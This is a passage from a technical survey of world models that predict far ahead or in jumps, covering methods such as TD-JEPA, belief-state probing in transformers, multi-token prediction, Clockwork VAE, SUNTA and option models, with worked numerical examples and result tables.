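Gregor and colleagues tested longer distances in an artificial city with randomly placed coloured buildings. The network received only first-person views and actions, and they used probes to try to recover the agent's position and a top-down map. With the best models, each new building appeared on the decoded map when it came into view and stayed there after the agent looked away.

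Gregor and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a distant frame with SimCore: picking it out from other frames (the contrastive method), producing a single best guess, and sampling from a distribution of possible frames (the generative method). With all three, position and map decoding improved as the prediction distance increased, up to a point. The contrastive method located the agent best but produced poor maps. The researchers suggest that in such varied cities it could distinguish frames without a map. The generative method produced the best maps and improved most with longer distances.

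A generative model was expected to have an advantage at long range, because more different frames are possible the further away the target is. If the next building could be red or blue, a network trained to minimize squared error predicts purple, while a generative model can assign a probability to each colour. A model can therefore learn from a distant target even when the target is uncertain, provided it can represent the alternatives.

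In DeepMind Lab, predicting over longer distances again gave better representations than predicting over shorter ones, but the agents' scores didn't improve. Gregor and colleagues note that the agents may have used landmarks on the horizon to find the goal without needing a map.

A probe can also miss information that a representation contains. One of the tested memories stored every past vector, yet the probe decoded poor maps from it. The information was probably there in a form that the probe couldn't extract.

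### TD-JEPA: the long-run future under many policies

All of these methods predict up to a chosen distance and learn from whatever behaviour is in the recordings. The newer *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) predicts the whole discounted future, separately for many policies. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design that predicts the encoded form of a target instead of its pixels.

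TD-JEPA has two encoders. The state encoder $\phi$ describes the current situation for control, and the task encoder $\psi$ describes future situations for rewards. For a robot in a building, $\phi$ might contain joint angles and speeds, while $\psi$ might contain the room it is in. A predictor $T$ takes the encoded state, an action $a$ and a code $z$ that stands for a policy, and estimates

$$T(\phi(s), a, z) \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \psi(s_{t+1})\Big].$$

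These discounted sums are called successor features. Suppose $\psi$ consists of two numbers, one for "in the hall" and one for "in the kitchen". With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that spends the next two steps in the hall and then stays in the kitchen has the successor features 1.9 and 8.1. If the reward is $-1$ for each step in the hall and $2$ for each step in the kitchen, the value is $2 \times 8.1 - 1.9 = 14.3$. As with the successor representation, a new reward changes only the weights.

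Waiting for the whole future would require recordings of every policy. TD-JEPA instead bootstraps from a single recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ by minimizing

$$\big\| T(\phi(s), a, z) - \psi(s') - \gamma\, T(\phi(s'), a', z) \big\|^2,$$

where the policy with code $z$ chooses $a'$. The program treats the last two terms as a fixed target. In the example, the next step is in the hall and the successor features after it are 1 and 9. The target is therefore $(1, 0) + 0.9 \times (1, 9) = (1.9, 8.1)$, as it should be. A second predictor trains $\psi$ in the same way, with the encoders' roles reversed.

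Each policy learns to choose the action with the largest product of $T$ and its code $z$. When a user later supplies rewards for a sample of states, linear regression finds the weights that best reproduce those rewards from $\psi$. The agent uses these weights as the code $z$ and runs the corresponding policy without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning.

Encoders that output only zeros would also minimize this loss, but Bagatella and colleagues prove that a simplified version doesn't collapse this way. If the predictors are always optimal for the current encoders, training leaves the covariance of the features unchanged, so features that start out varied stay varied. The practical algorithm also penalizes correlated features.

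Bagatella and colleagues also prove that, with a finite list of states and linear predictors, each gradient step moves the encoders towards a compact approximation of the successor measures of all the policies. The accuracy of that approximation limits the error in the value of any reward function. The basic proof assumes that, under every policy, a move from one state to another is as likely as the move back. A policy that drives to the kitchen and stays there violates this assumption. They say a longer proof can relax the assumptions, but they still list asymmetric movement as a problem for future work.

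TD-JEPA was tested on 65 tasks of walking, navigation and object manipulation. Two of the comparison methods make it possible to separate the effect of how far ahead a method predicts from the effect of which policy it predicts. One predicts a single step of the recorded behaviour, and the other predicts many steps. All three methods used the same architecture and comparable tuning.

| Tasks and input | One step, recorded behaviour | Many steps, recorded behaviour | TD-JEPA |
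|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Movement, images (score out of 1,000) | 514 | 582 | 629 |
| Movement, direct measurements (score out of 1,000) | 619 | 645 | 661 |
| Reaching goals, images (success) | 40.3% | 41.6% | 41.3% |
| Reaching goals, direct measurements (success) | 26.4% | 30.4% | 38.0% |

Predicting further ahead helped in every row, though barely in the third. Predicting the agent's own policies helped in three of four. These representations also led to better behaviour, unlike the better maps in Gregor and colleagues' experiment. The advantage over other kinds of zero-shot method is less consistent. With direct measurements, an older method called forward-backward did slightly better on goal-reaching tasks, and in one maze it succeeded in 51.6% of attempts, compared with 20.2% for TD-JEPA. On tasks with two cubes, its success rates were only 3 to 4%.

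TD-JEPA predicts far ahead in one evaluation, and the result is enough for choosing an action, but it can't chain its predictions. The pair (1.9, 8.1) summarizes many moments and is not a state the cleaner could be in, so a second jump can't start from it.

### How a next-token model can hold a belief state

A language model normally trains to predict just one token ahead, but it can still learn about the distant future. As the five squares showed, two pasts may lead to the same prediction for the next observation but different predictions for a later one, so a model that treats them as equivalent will make worse predictions later.

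Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this on data from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state produces each token and then changes. If the row vector $\eta$ lists the probabilities of the hidden states, the correct belief after a token $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where the matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of producing $x$ and moving to each next state. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

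Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token of such processes. They used linear regression to look for the correct beliefs in the residual stream, the vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer. For one process with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal pattern, and the same pattern appeared in the residual stream. The pattern emerged gradually during training and vanished when the researchers shuffled the labels.

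A harder test used a process that produces two random bits, then a third that depends on both. This process has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the full beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), but only weakly matched differences in next-token probabilities ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network was trained to predict only the next token, yet it kept information needed only for predicting later ones.

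However, the complete belief appeared only when the researchers combined the vectors from all layers. This fits *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), which proves that perfect next-token prediction doesn't guarantee a belief state in the final vector.

### Looking further ahead during training

A simple puzzle shows how a next-token model can fail to plan. Several paths lead outwards from a central point, and the model must write the path to a given end point. During training it always sees the correct path so far, so after the first move it only has to copy the one possible next step from the list of connections. Only the first move requires looking ahead, and once the model has learned to copy, little training signal remains for learning that move. With five paths, the model guesses the first move and succeeds one time in five.

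Hu and colleagues added a second encoder that reads a later passage backwards. Their model must predict the token that follows the beginning of the text and the token that precedes the later passage. That passage can also be empty, in which case the model predicts the last token of the whole text, then the one before it, and so on. The state at the beginning must therefore contain enough information to reconstruct everything that follows. The model solved all three versions of the puzzle they tried, and probes could recover every future point of the path from the model's first state. The original version trained about 15 times more slowly than an ordinary transformer, and an improved version about four times more slowly.

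Multi-token prediction is simpler. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, attached several output heads to one network, each predicting a different future token. Their model with 13 billion parameters solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than a comparable next-token model. The benefit grew with model size, and *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) notes that small models gain little. The benefit may also be larger when training data is scarce. In a block-stacking task in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), one model that predicted two tokens raised accuracy from 45.6% to 51.3% with the smallest training set, but only from 77.9% to 79.3% with the largest.

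Multi-token prediction doesn't guarantee a belief state either, as Hu and colleagues also prove. Suppose the next two bits are always equal after one past and always different after another. Each bit alone has a probability of one half in both cases, so separate heads make the same predictions after both pasts, even though the futures differ. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes a related problem. Training on a later token pulls together the representations of pasts that lead to it, whatever happens in between, which can create shortcuts that the rules don't allow.

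Next-latent prediction, the method Teoh and colleagues tested on taxi routes, trains a small network to predict the transformer's next hidden state from the current one and the next token. They also varied the training horizon on a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Lengthening the horizon from 1 to 8 raised the accuracy of multi-token prediction from 39.2% to 57.3%, but that of next-latent prediction only from 54.8% to 58.7%. As in TD-VAE, information about distant tokens can pass back one step at a time.

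Probes that predicted tokens up to 20 places ahead from a single frozen state gave a similar result on short children's stories. States from next-latent prediction gave the best long-range predictions, even with a horizon of 1. States from multi-token prediction quickly became less useful with distance and were also worse for predicting the next token.

The gains on ordinary language were small. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the better next-latent model averaged 59.2% on multiple-choice tests, against 58.8% for plain next-token training, and was slightly worse at predicting the next token. Even so, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adopts the one-step form of the method.

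### Text models that jump

The methods of Hu, Gloeckle and Teoh train models to predict further ahead, but the finished models normally generate one token at a time. The methods can also draft several tokens for the main model to check. Next-latent prediction drafts tokens with a step-by-step rollout in latent space, running its small network repeatedly, and this made generation up to 3.3 times faster.

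*Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) goes further and trains a model to generate a whole span of tokens in one evaluation, without skipping any positions. *L-MTP*, as described in *AdaMTP* (2026), skips positions by predicting non-adjacent tokens.

*StepJEPA* (2026) is the closest match to a jumpy world model. It encodes each written step of a solution as a group of latent vectors and learns to predict the next step's vectors. When it solves a new problem, it predicts one latent step after another, each replacing a whole passage of text, and writes only the final answer.

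StepJEPA trains these predictions with squared error, which can work badly when a problem has several good next steps. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) argues that a single best guess in latent space works only if the average of the possible targets is itself a sensible target. For text, the average often isn't sensible. A network can then reduce its error by giving the alternatives similar representations, which pushes it towards collapse. Next-latent prediction avoids the problem because its small network receives the actual next token, which removes the uncertainty about the target.

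A low error in latent space proves little by itself. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a collapsed state makes this error vanish, while token predictions become no better than guesses made without the context. Perfect token predictions aren't enough either, because a latent rollout can drift in directions that don't affect the output layer's predictions. The paper therefore recommends measuring both errors, along with the number of independent directions in the state.

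### Do models of real language use such beliefs?

The hidden processes in Shai and colleagues' experiments had three to five states and two or three tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that such a process determines the entire artificial language, so success on that language doesn't show that a model tracks beliefs in real text.

Large models can at least form these representations without special training. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary language model, long sequences from hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs from its activations, and for all but one process they were more accurate than the true next-token probabilities would allow. But the sequences were artificial, and a probe fitted to one version of a process worked poorly on a version with very different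 probabilities.

None of these probes can show that a model uses the belief. Shai and colleagues found the correct beliefs in the network but acknowledge that they did not test whether it calculates them by Bayesian updating. A stronger test changes the suspected belief inside the network and checks whether the predictions change as they should. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a large pretrained language model for groups of features with the geometric shape of a belief. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention of this kind.

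## Choosing the length of the jump

In the lighting example, the model learned most from a training target about 25 steps ahead. The finished model needs a separate rule for how far to jump. The simplest rule is a fixed number of steps. Other methods let the length depend on what is easy to predict, or end each jump at an event such as a ball bouncing or a door opening.

### A fixed stride

Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning*, kept every $c$-th frame of each recording, joined the $c$ actions in between into one long input and added up the $c$ rewards. They trained an ordinary model on the thinned-out data. This cuts the computation for a rollout roughly by a factor of $c$, and using a fixed jump length means that the choice of length needs no training. But the model can only predict at multiples of $c$ steps. With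 $c = 10$ and a horizon of 25 steps, the program makes two jumps and stops at step 20.

Saxena, Ba and Hafner presented the Clockwork VAE in *Clockwork Variational Autoencoders* (2021). The model uses all the frames. It stacks several levels of latent states, and each level updates $k$ times less often than the one below, so level $l$ updates every $k^{l-1}$ frames. With $k = 6$, the three levels update every 1, 6 and 36 frames. Between updates, a level keeps its state, which serves as context for the faster levels.

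All levels train together on an evidence lower bound with a KL penalty at each update. A wall colour stored at the top level incurs this penalty once in 36 frames, while a level that had to extract it from every image would incur it 36 times. Slowly changing information therefore tends to move to the higher levels. When the researchers withheld the images from the top level of a model trained on mazes, the predicted camera position stayed correct but the wall textures became random.

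Given 36 frames of *Minecraft* video, the Clockwork VAE predicted accurately for over 400 more, while earlier models failed by about frame 150. In videos of moving digits, it kept the digits' identities for 1,000 frames, although it lost their exact positions after about 100. Updating some levels less often helped, since a version that updated every level at every frame came second on average across four datasets.

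Using three levels improves accuracy but doesn't save computation. To generate 360 frames, the levels make 360, 60 and 10 transitions, which together are more than a single-level model needs. The top level could jump ahead alone because it doesn't depend on the lower levels during generation, but the tests measured complete videos.

Raising $k$ from 2 to 8 kept the digit predictions accurate for longer. At $k = 8$, however, the top level updates every 64 frames and the training sequences had only 100, so it made just one transition per sequence. That is enough to learn to hold a digit's identity, but hardly enough to learn how slow things change. (H-JEPA, a proposed stack of world models, also uses fixed strides.)

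TD-VAE trains on random gaps, so it is not limited to one jump length. But a network that takes the gap as an input has to learn to predict over every length in the range, and each length gets only a share of the training pairs. Other models draw the length from a geometric distribution, so the discount factor sets the average jump. In all these cases, the length still does not depend on what is happening in the environment.

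### Whichever frame fits best

When someone lays a half-full bottle on its side, the water sloshes unpredictably and then settles. The settled surface is easier to predict than the sloshing, even though it comes later. Two groups used this idea in 2018: Neitz, Parascandolo and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Skip Intervals*, and Jayaraman, Ebert and colleagues (2018), in *Time-Agnostic Prediction*, from whom the bottle comes. Both compare the predicted frame $\hat x$ with several future frames and train on the best match:

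$$\mathcal{L} = \min_{1 \le t \le H} \mathcal{E}(\hat x, x_t).$$

Suppose a ball drops into a funnel. Its horizontal positions in the next three frames are either 2, 7, 5 or 8, 3, 5, with equal probability. A model that predicts the next frame can't get its average error below 3, because the ball will be at 2 or 8. Under the minimum loss, which counts only the error on the closest-matching frame, a model that always predicts 5 has no error, because the ball is at 5 in the third frame in both cases. Training can therefore find the three-frame jump without anyone specifying its length.

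Training on the best match can also get stuck. If the model starts out predicting 7, the best match is the 7 in the first case and the 8 in the second. The average error is 0.5, and no small change to the prediction lowers it. Neitz's group started training with randomly chosen target frames and gradually switched to the best match. In the example, random targets pull the prediction towards 5, the average of all six positions, and from there the third frame is the best match.

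After each match, training continues from the matched frame, using either the real frame or the model's own prediction as the next input. Neitz and colleagues allowed jumps of up to about 20 frames. They tested the method on a ball falling through funnels onto one of five platforms, and on an agent moving through rooms until it reached a red or a blue dead end. With 500 training recordings per task, the method predicted the outcome correctly more often than models with fixed strides of one or two frames, and needed fewer evaluations. The researchers designed both tasks to suit the method, since the details it skips don't affect the outcome.

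The minimum loss can also select the nearest frame every time, which gives a one-step model again. A robot arm at rest looks almost the same one frame later, so the first frame is often the easiest match. When Jayaraman and colleagues used the plain minimum to train a model to predict how an arm would pick up an object, the predicted images stayed very close to the start.

Their remedy divides each error by a preference $w(t)$ that grows with time, and selects the frame with the smallest result. Training then uses the undivided error for that frame, because otherwise mistakes on the preferred frames would count for less. For 15-frame recordings they set $w(t) = \beta + t/15$, so a small $\beta$ favours later frames more strongly. Suppose one predicted image has errors of 0.26, 0.30 and 0.42 when compared with frames 1, 8 and 15:

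| Frame | Error | Divided by $w$, $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.26 | **0.026** | 0.126 | 0.459 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.028 | **0.118** | 0.290 |
| 15 | 0.42 | 0.038 | 0.140 | **0.280** |

The selected frame moves from the first to the eighth to the last. The experiment showed a similar progression. At $\beta = 10$ the images stayed near the start, at 7, 4 and 2 they showed the gripper on the object just before lifting, and at 0.5 they showed a blurred object after lifting. The data therefore determine the length of the jump only after the designer has chosen how much to favour distance.

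In another test, the model received the first and last frames and predicted one in between. On three simulated tasks, its errors were 21%, 26.5% and 53.2% lower than those of a model trained to predict the middle frame. This comparison favors the first model, because the score compares each prediction with the frame it matches best, and only the first model was trained to find that match.

Planning is a fairer test. A planner pushing three objects left them an average of 12.9 cm from their targets when it used the predicted image as an intermediate goal, 15.8 cm when it had no intermediate goal, and 17.6 cm when it used a predicted middle frame. A badly chosen intermediate goal was therefore worse than none. With two objects, the three results were within about a centimetre of each other.

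Neither method predicts when the matched frame will occur. A robot cleaner's planner could predict that the robot will be at the kitchen door, but not whether it will get there before the battery runs out. Both methods also jump from frame to frame, and a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so Neitz's group drew the ball's previous position into each frame.

### A learned switch

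Event-based methods divide a recording into segments and jump from one segment to the next. In *Variational Temporal Abstraction* (VTA; Kim, Ahn and Bengio, 2019), a slow latent state describes the segment and a fast one describes the current frame. At every step, a yes-or-no variable determines whether the segment ends. The slow state stays the same until then, when the slow transition model produces a new one and the fast state restarts from it. To jump, VTA runs only the slow transition model, once per segment.

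The model learns the boundaries and both kinds of state together by maximizing an evidence lower bound. A separate network infers the boundaries from the whole recording. The designer also sets a maximum number of segments and a maximum length for each. For 20-frame videos of bouncing balls, Kim and colleagues allowed five segments of up to ten frames, and the boundaries fell where balls bounced or changed colour. Without these limits, the model became an ordinary one-step model.

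In a 3D maze, the segments came to match the hallways. An agent that used the jumps to search for a goal did better than one that used a one-step model with the same amount of computation, and it finished most episodes within 50 of the 100 permitted steps. The maze suited the method because the agent couldn't turn round inside a hallway, so it had nothing to decide until the next junction.

### Changes in a context code

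THICK, from Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics*, adds a small context code $c_t$ to Dreamer's latent state. A gate controls whether the code changes, and training penalizes the number of changes. Training also requires the model to make rough predictions without its main memory, so the code has to contain something useful. From any time $t$, the jump goes to the next change:

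$$\tau(t) = \min\{\tau > t : c_\tau \neq c_{\tau-1}\ \text{or the episode ends}\}.$$

A second network predicts the latent state and action just before that change, along with the elapsed time and the accumulated reward. The low-level model uses this prediction to calculate the new context, and the next jump starts there. Because several events could come next, the second network also learns a small set of codes for the alternatives, such as grasping a ball or pushing it.

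In a game with a locked room, the context changed when the agent found the key, picked it up, opened the door and left. Gumbsch and colleagues then combined Dreamer's value estimates with estimates from the jumps, which had a weight of 10%. The combined agent matched or beat Dreamer on every task in this family of games. Jumps can spread knowledge of a reward more quickly once the agent has found it, and the combined agent's lead tended to grow as the researchers lengthened a corridor between the agent and its goal, until neither agent found the reward.

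In model predictive control of a robot arm, jumps made no notable difference on a short task with frequent rewards, but they increased returns when rewards were sparse or the task was longer. The penalty on context changes determines how long the jumps are. Ideally, the designer tunes this penalty for each task, although one value worked for similar tasks.

### Surprise as a boundary

Iiyama, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SUNTA*, place boundaries where a one-step model predicts badly. Their measure of surprise is the KL divergence that Dreamer reduces in training, between the inferred latent state $q$ and the predicted one $p$:

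$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s_t \mid s_{<t}, x_t)\,\|\,p(s_t \mid s_{<t})\big).$$

Suppose a ball keeps its colour while it flies and takes one of eight colours at random when it bounces. If the model gives the correct colour a probability of 0.99 during flight, the surprise is 0.014 bits during flight and 3 bits at a bounce. An algorithm that looks for peaks in the surprise finds the bounces.

Training both levels together removes the signal used to find the boundaries. Once the upper level has learned the rule behind the colours, it passes the next colour to the lower level, whose prediction error then no longer peaks at the boundary on which the upper level was built. Iiyama and colleagues avoid this by training the lower level first and freezing it, then finding the boundaries and training the upper level on the resulting segments.

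A rollout has no new frames to compare with, so the program decodes the upper state into a sequence of lower states and checks how well this sequence still fits the upper level's prediction. It starts the next segment when the mismatch peaks, so it has to generate the individual steps to find out how long a segment lasts.

In one test world, a ball's colour after each bounce depended on its colour six bounces earlier. The others were a 3D maze and a series of rooms whose textures depended on a room visited about 120 steps earlier. The table shows the similarity between predicted and real frames over 250 steps, where 1 means identical. RSSM is the one-step model used in PlaNet and Dreamer.

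| Model | Ball | Maze | Rooms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RSSM | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.686 |
| VTA | 0.883 | 0.471 | 0.259 |
| SUNTA | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.858 |

When fixed ten-frame segments replaced the surprise rule, the similarity in the ball world was 0.918, about the same as for RSSM. The apparent conflict with the Clockwork VAE results comes from a difference between the tests. A digit keeps its identity throughout the video, so any slow clock can preserve it. The ball's colour changes with every bounce, and the number of bounces in ten frames varies, so an upper level with a fixed clock also has to keep track of how many occurred.

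All three worlds have abrupt events, which suit this method best. In an environment that is equally unpredictable at every moment, such as a crowded pavement, the surprise signal might have no clear peaks.

### Duration as distance

*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2026) presents a world model that encodes the length of a jump in the latent states themselves. The model is designed for problems such as planning routes over several days with a limited travel budget, or choosing which members of a social network should receive a message so that it spreads. The planner picks a learned subgoal, a second policy sets a budget of steps for it, and a low-level policy acts until the subgoal ends or the budget runs out. The world model predicts the latent state at the end of the jump in one evaluation.

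Let $d$ be the distance between the latent states before and after a move. Three training terms link $d$ to time:

- One step should move the latent state by no more than a small distance $\kappa$.
- A jump for subgoal $z$ should move it by at least a learned margin $m(z)$.
- Of two executed subgoals, the one that took longer should have the larger sum $d + m(z)$.

If no single step covers more than $\kappa = 0.05$ and the margin is 0.8, reaching the subgoal takes at least $0.8/0.05 = 16$ steps. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this bound that allows for errors. If the latent prediction is off by 0.2 and the average step exceeds the limit by 0.01, the minimum falls to $(0.8 - 0.2)/0.06 = 10$ steps.

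The bound works in only one direction, since a long trip can end close to where it started, as when a robot cleaner drives round the whole flat and returns to its dock. The planner applies the same discount to each subgoal whether it takes 2 steps or 20, which simplifies the search but distorts the value of slow subgoals.

On route planning with 500 locations and the largest budget tested, the full system scored 31.6, compared with 13.0 for an earlier method that assigned budgets without subgoals. The system scored 22.8 without the three distance terms and 28.6 with one fixed margin for all subgoals. The terms clearly helped, but the gain from learned margins is within the statistical uncertainty. The differences were proportionally smaller in the social-network task, where the system scored 314.7 without the terms, 322.0 with a fixed margin and 324.2 in full. The ablations didn't test predicting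 the duration directly, as THICK does, so they don't show that distance is a better way to represent it.

### Too short, too long or in the wrong place

Neitz et al. argue that the best jump has the lowest error per unit of time. Over a very short interval almost nothing changes, so the prediction is close to a copy of its input, but even tiny errors compound over many predictions. If the error is 0.01 for one step, 0.05 for ten and 0.8 for forty, the error per step is 0.01, 0.005 and 0.02, and the ten-step jump is best. They hypothesize that the error per step falls and then rises as jumps get longer, but they don't measure it.

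SUNTA's sensitivity test comes closer to a measurement. The researchers varied how prominent a peak in surprise had to be to count as a boundary. Raising this threshold produces fewer, longer segments.

| Threshold | Similarity, ball | Similarity, maze |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.001 (too many boundaries) | 0.917 | 0.706 |
| 0.1 (used in the main tests) | 0.986 | 0.942 |
| 1.0 (too few boundaries) | 0.903 | 0.491 |

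Making the segments too short or too long lost most of the benefit, but too long was worse. In the maze, the version with short segments still beat RSSM's 0.635, while the version with long segments fell well below it. The main drawback of short jumps is that they save little computation. A long jump has to account for everything that could happen on the way. If a cleaner passes three forks during one jump, it could end up in any of eight places. A model that predicts a single outcome blurs them together, like the lifted object at $\beta = 0.5$, and a probabilistic model has to learn eight probabilities from the same data.

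Learned boundaries can avoid both problems, but they can also fail, and then the whole upper level learns from badly cut segments. In the SUNTA tests, VTA matched only some of the true boundaries and predicted worse than RSSM in all three worlds, although a competing group ran it. SUNTA's own design scored 0.883, below a one-step model's 0.904, when both levels trained together. Fixed segments trained one level at a time did no worse than a one-step model, so a fixed stride is the safer choice when an environment has no clear events or nobody can check where the boundaries fall.

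## Jumps that follow an action sequence or a skill

TD-VAE's jumps predict only what usually follows in its training recordings, so a planner can't use them to compare courses of action. The model would need an input that describes how the agent will behave during the jump.

A jumpy model can take a list of actions as input, as in M³. But a fixed list of wheel commands stays the same if the cat sits down in the way. A skill, or option, chooses each action from what the sensors show at that moment, so it can steer round the cat and still end at the kitchen door. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate approach, replacing the raw actions with a learned code for a short action sequence.

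*Multi-time Models for Temporally Abstract Planning* extends Sutton's 1995 theory. The agent learns a separate model for each way of behaving, and the planner chooses among them.

### An option and its model

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as an initiation set of states in which it can start, a policy that chooses the actions, and a termination condition $\beta(s)$ that gives the probability of stopping in state $s$. For example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. A single action also counts as an option that always stops after one step, so a planner can mix long and short moves.

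The model of an option $o$ has two parts. For a starting state $s$, the first is the expected reward along the way, where $k$ is the random number of steps the option takes:

$$r^o_s = \mathbb{E}\big[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k}\big].$$

The second predicts where the option ends. If $p(s', k)$ is the probability that it stops in state $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps, then

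$$p^o_{ss'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, p(s', k).$$

This number combines the probability of an end state with the delay in reaching it. To find the value of choosing the option, the planner multiplies each end state's number by the value $V(s')$ of continuing from there, and adds the reward:

$$Q(s, o) = r^o_s + \sum_{s'} p^o_{ss'}\, V(s').$$

Suppose the cleaner has a skill for driving to the kitchen, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Half the time the door is open, and the skill ends in the kitchen after 4 steps, with later rewards worth 10. Otherwise the cleaner looks for another way in, and the skill ends in the hall after 64 steps, with later rewards worth 0. The cleaner gets no reward on the way. The model stores discounted probabilities of $0.5 \times 0.99^4 = 0.480$ for the kitchen and $0.5 \times 0.99^{64} = 0.263$ for the hall, so the value of the skill is $0.480 \times 10 + 0.263 \times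 0 = 4.80$.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated planning with such models in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each action moved the agent in the intended direction two thirds of the time. The planner also had eight options, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways, with a correct model of each. In each round, the planner recalculated the value of every cell based on where the options from that cell led. With single actions, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round. When the goal was in a hallway, the hallway options gave the planner an optimal policy for every cell after two rounds.

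When the goal was in the middle of a room, planning with hallway options alone could not completely solve the task, because those options stop only at hallways. With both kinds of option, values spread cell by cell for two rounds until they reached a hallway, then room by room. By the fourth round, they were nearly correct everywhere.

If the option models are correct, the agent achieves the value it planned for, though this may be less than it could have achieved with single actions. Adding options doesn't always speed up planning. Sutton and colleagues cite a result in which extra options slowed it down because the initial value estimates were too high.

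A name like "drive to the kitchen" describes a skill's purpose, but the model has to predict what the skill will actually do. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a skill may stop because it succeeded, failed or ran out of time, so stopping does not show that it worked. Successor-measure models fit the same scheme, since Farebrother and colleagues describe their policies as options that stop after a random number of steps.

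### Robot skills and ten-step jumps

The hallway options came with ready-made policies and models. In *Leveraging Jumpy Models for Planning and Fast Learning in Robotic Domains*, Jingwei Zhang and colleagues at DeepMind learned the policies and models from recordings of a simulated robot arm with a red, a green and a blue object. Each recording contained two simple behaviours in a row, each lasting 200 steps and chosen at random from a list of eleven. The list included opening the gripper, moving along an axis, lifting the red object and holding it above the blue one.

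The method cuts the recordings into pieces of ten steps. An encoder compresses the states in each piece into a code $z$ of 32 numbers, and two networks learn to use the code:

- An action network receives the current state and $z$, and reproduces each recorded action.
- A jumpy model receives the first state and $z$, and predicts the state ten steps later.

The code therefore represents both a way of moving and its effect. A KL penalty keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so a planner can sample new ones from it. The planner draws 1,000 sequences of codes, predicts the states each sequence leads to, and adds up the task's reward at those states. It then runs the first skill of the best sequence for a few steps and plans again.

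The table shows the average total reward per 400-step episode, out of a possible 400. The one-step planner used the same design, but with pieces of one step instead of ten.

| Task | In the recordings | Random skills | Jumpy planner | One-step planner |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach red | yes | 71 | 374 | 376 |
| Lift red | yes | 16 | 308 | 130 |
| Hold red above blue | yes | 14 | 279 | 73 |
| Stack red on blue | no | 8 | 170 | 57 |
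| Hold red above green | no | 13 | 266 | 85 |
| Stack red on green | no | 8 | 163 | 46 |
| Bring red | no | 15 | 226 | 133 |
| Reach green | no | 36 | 241 | 376 |
| Lift green | no | 13 | 60 | 115 |

The jumpy planner did far better on most tasks, including four that the recordings didn't contain. It did worse on both tasks that involve only the green object. The arm never held that object in the recordings, so there was no skill code for lifting it. A one-step model is less affected by such gaps because small arm movements follow the same rules whichever object is nearby.

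Each entry in the table is the best result from several settings, and in eight of the nine tasks the jumpy planner did best when it looked only one jump, or ten steps, ahead. The table therefore doesn't prove that looking further ahead helps. A one-step planner that also looked ten steps ahead scored just 90 for lifting the red object. Errors may have accumulated over its ten predictions. The low score could also be because random single commands rarely produce a grasp, while a random skill resembles something the arm has done before. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

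Chaining more jumps usually lowered the scores. For reaching the green object, the score fell from 241 with one jump to 118 with five. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to accumulated errors. They also trained new policies by reinforcement learning. On most tasks, a policy that chose skill codes improved sooner than one that learned the arm's individual actions from scratch, but the codes did not help with lifting the green object.

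### Five outputs and a rule for combining them

A jump that always lasts ten steps needs no prediction of its duration. For skills that stop at different times, Luo and Li have their model predict five things:

- the latent state $z'$ at the end of the jump
- the duration $D$ in steps
- the discounted reward $R$ collected on the way
- whether the skill stopped ($m = 1$) or was still running ($m = 0$)
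- whether the whole episode ended ($e = 1$) or not ($e = 0$)

Each jump also has a maximum length. If $m$ and $e$ are both 0, the jump reached this limit while the skill was still running.

The last two outputs affect a planner differently. When a skill stops, the planner chooses another and counts the rewards that may follow, but once the episode ends, there are no more rewards to count. A cleaner whose battery runs out at the kitchen door is in nearly the same place as one that has arrived successfully, but it can receive no further reward.

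Two jumps with the same skill and the same maximum length combine into one jump of up to twice that length. Let $a = (1-m_1)(1-e_1)$, which is 1 if the skill was still running after the first jump and 0 otherwise. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
z' &= z'_1 + a\,(z'_2 - z'_1), & D &= D_1 + a\,D_2, & R &= R_1 + a\,\gamma^{D_1} R_2,\\
m &= m_1 + a\,m_2, & e &= e_1 + a\,e_2. & &
\end{aligned}
$$

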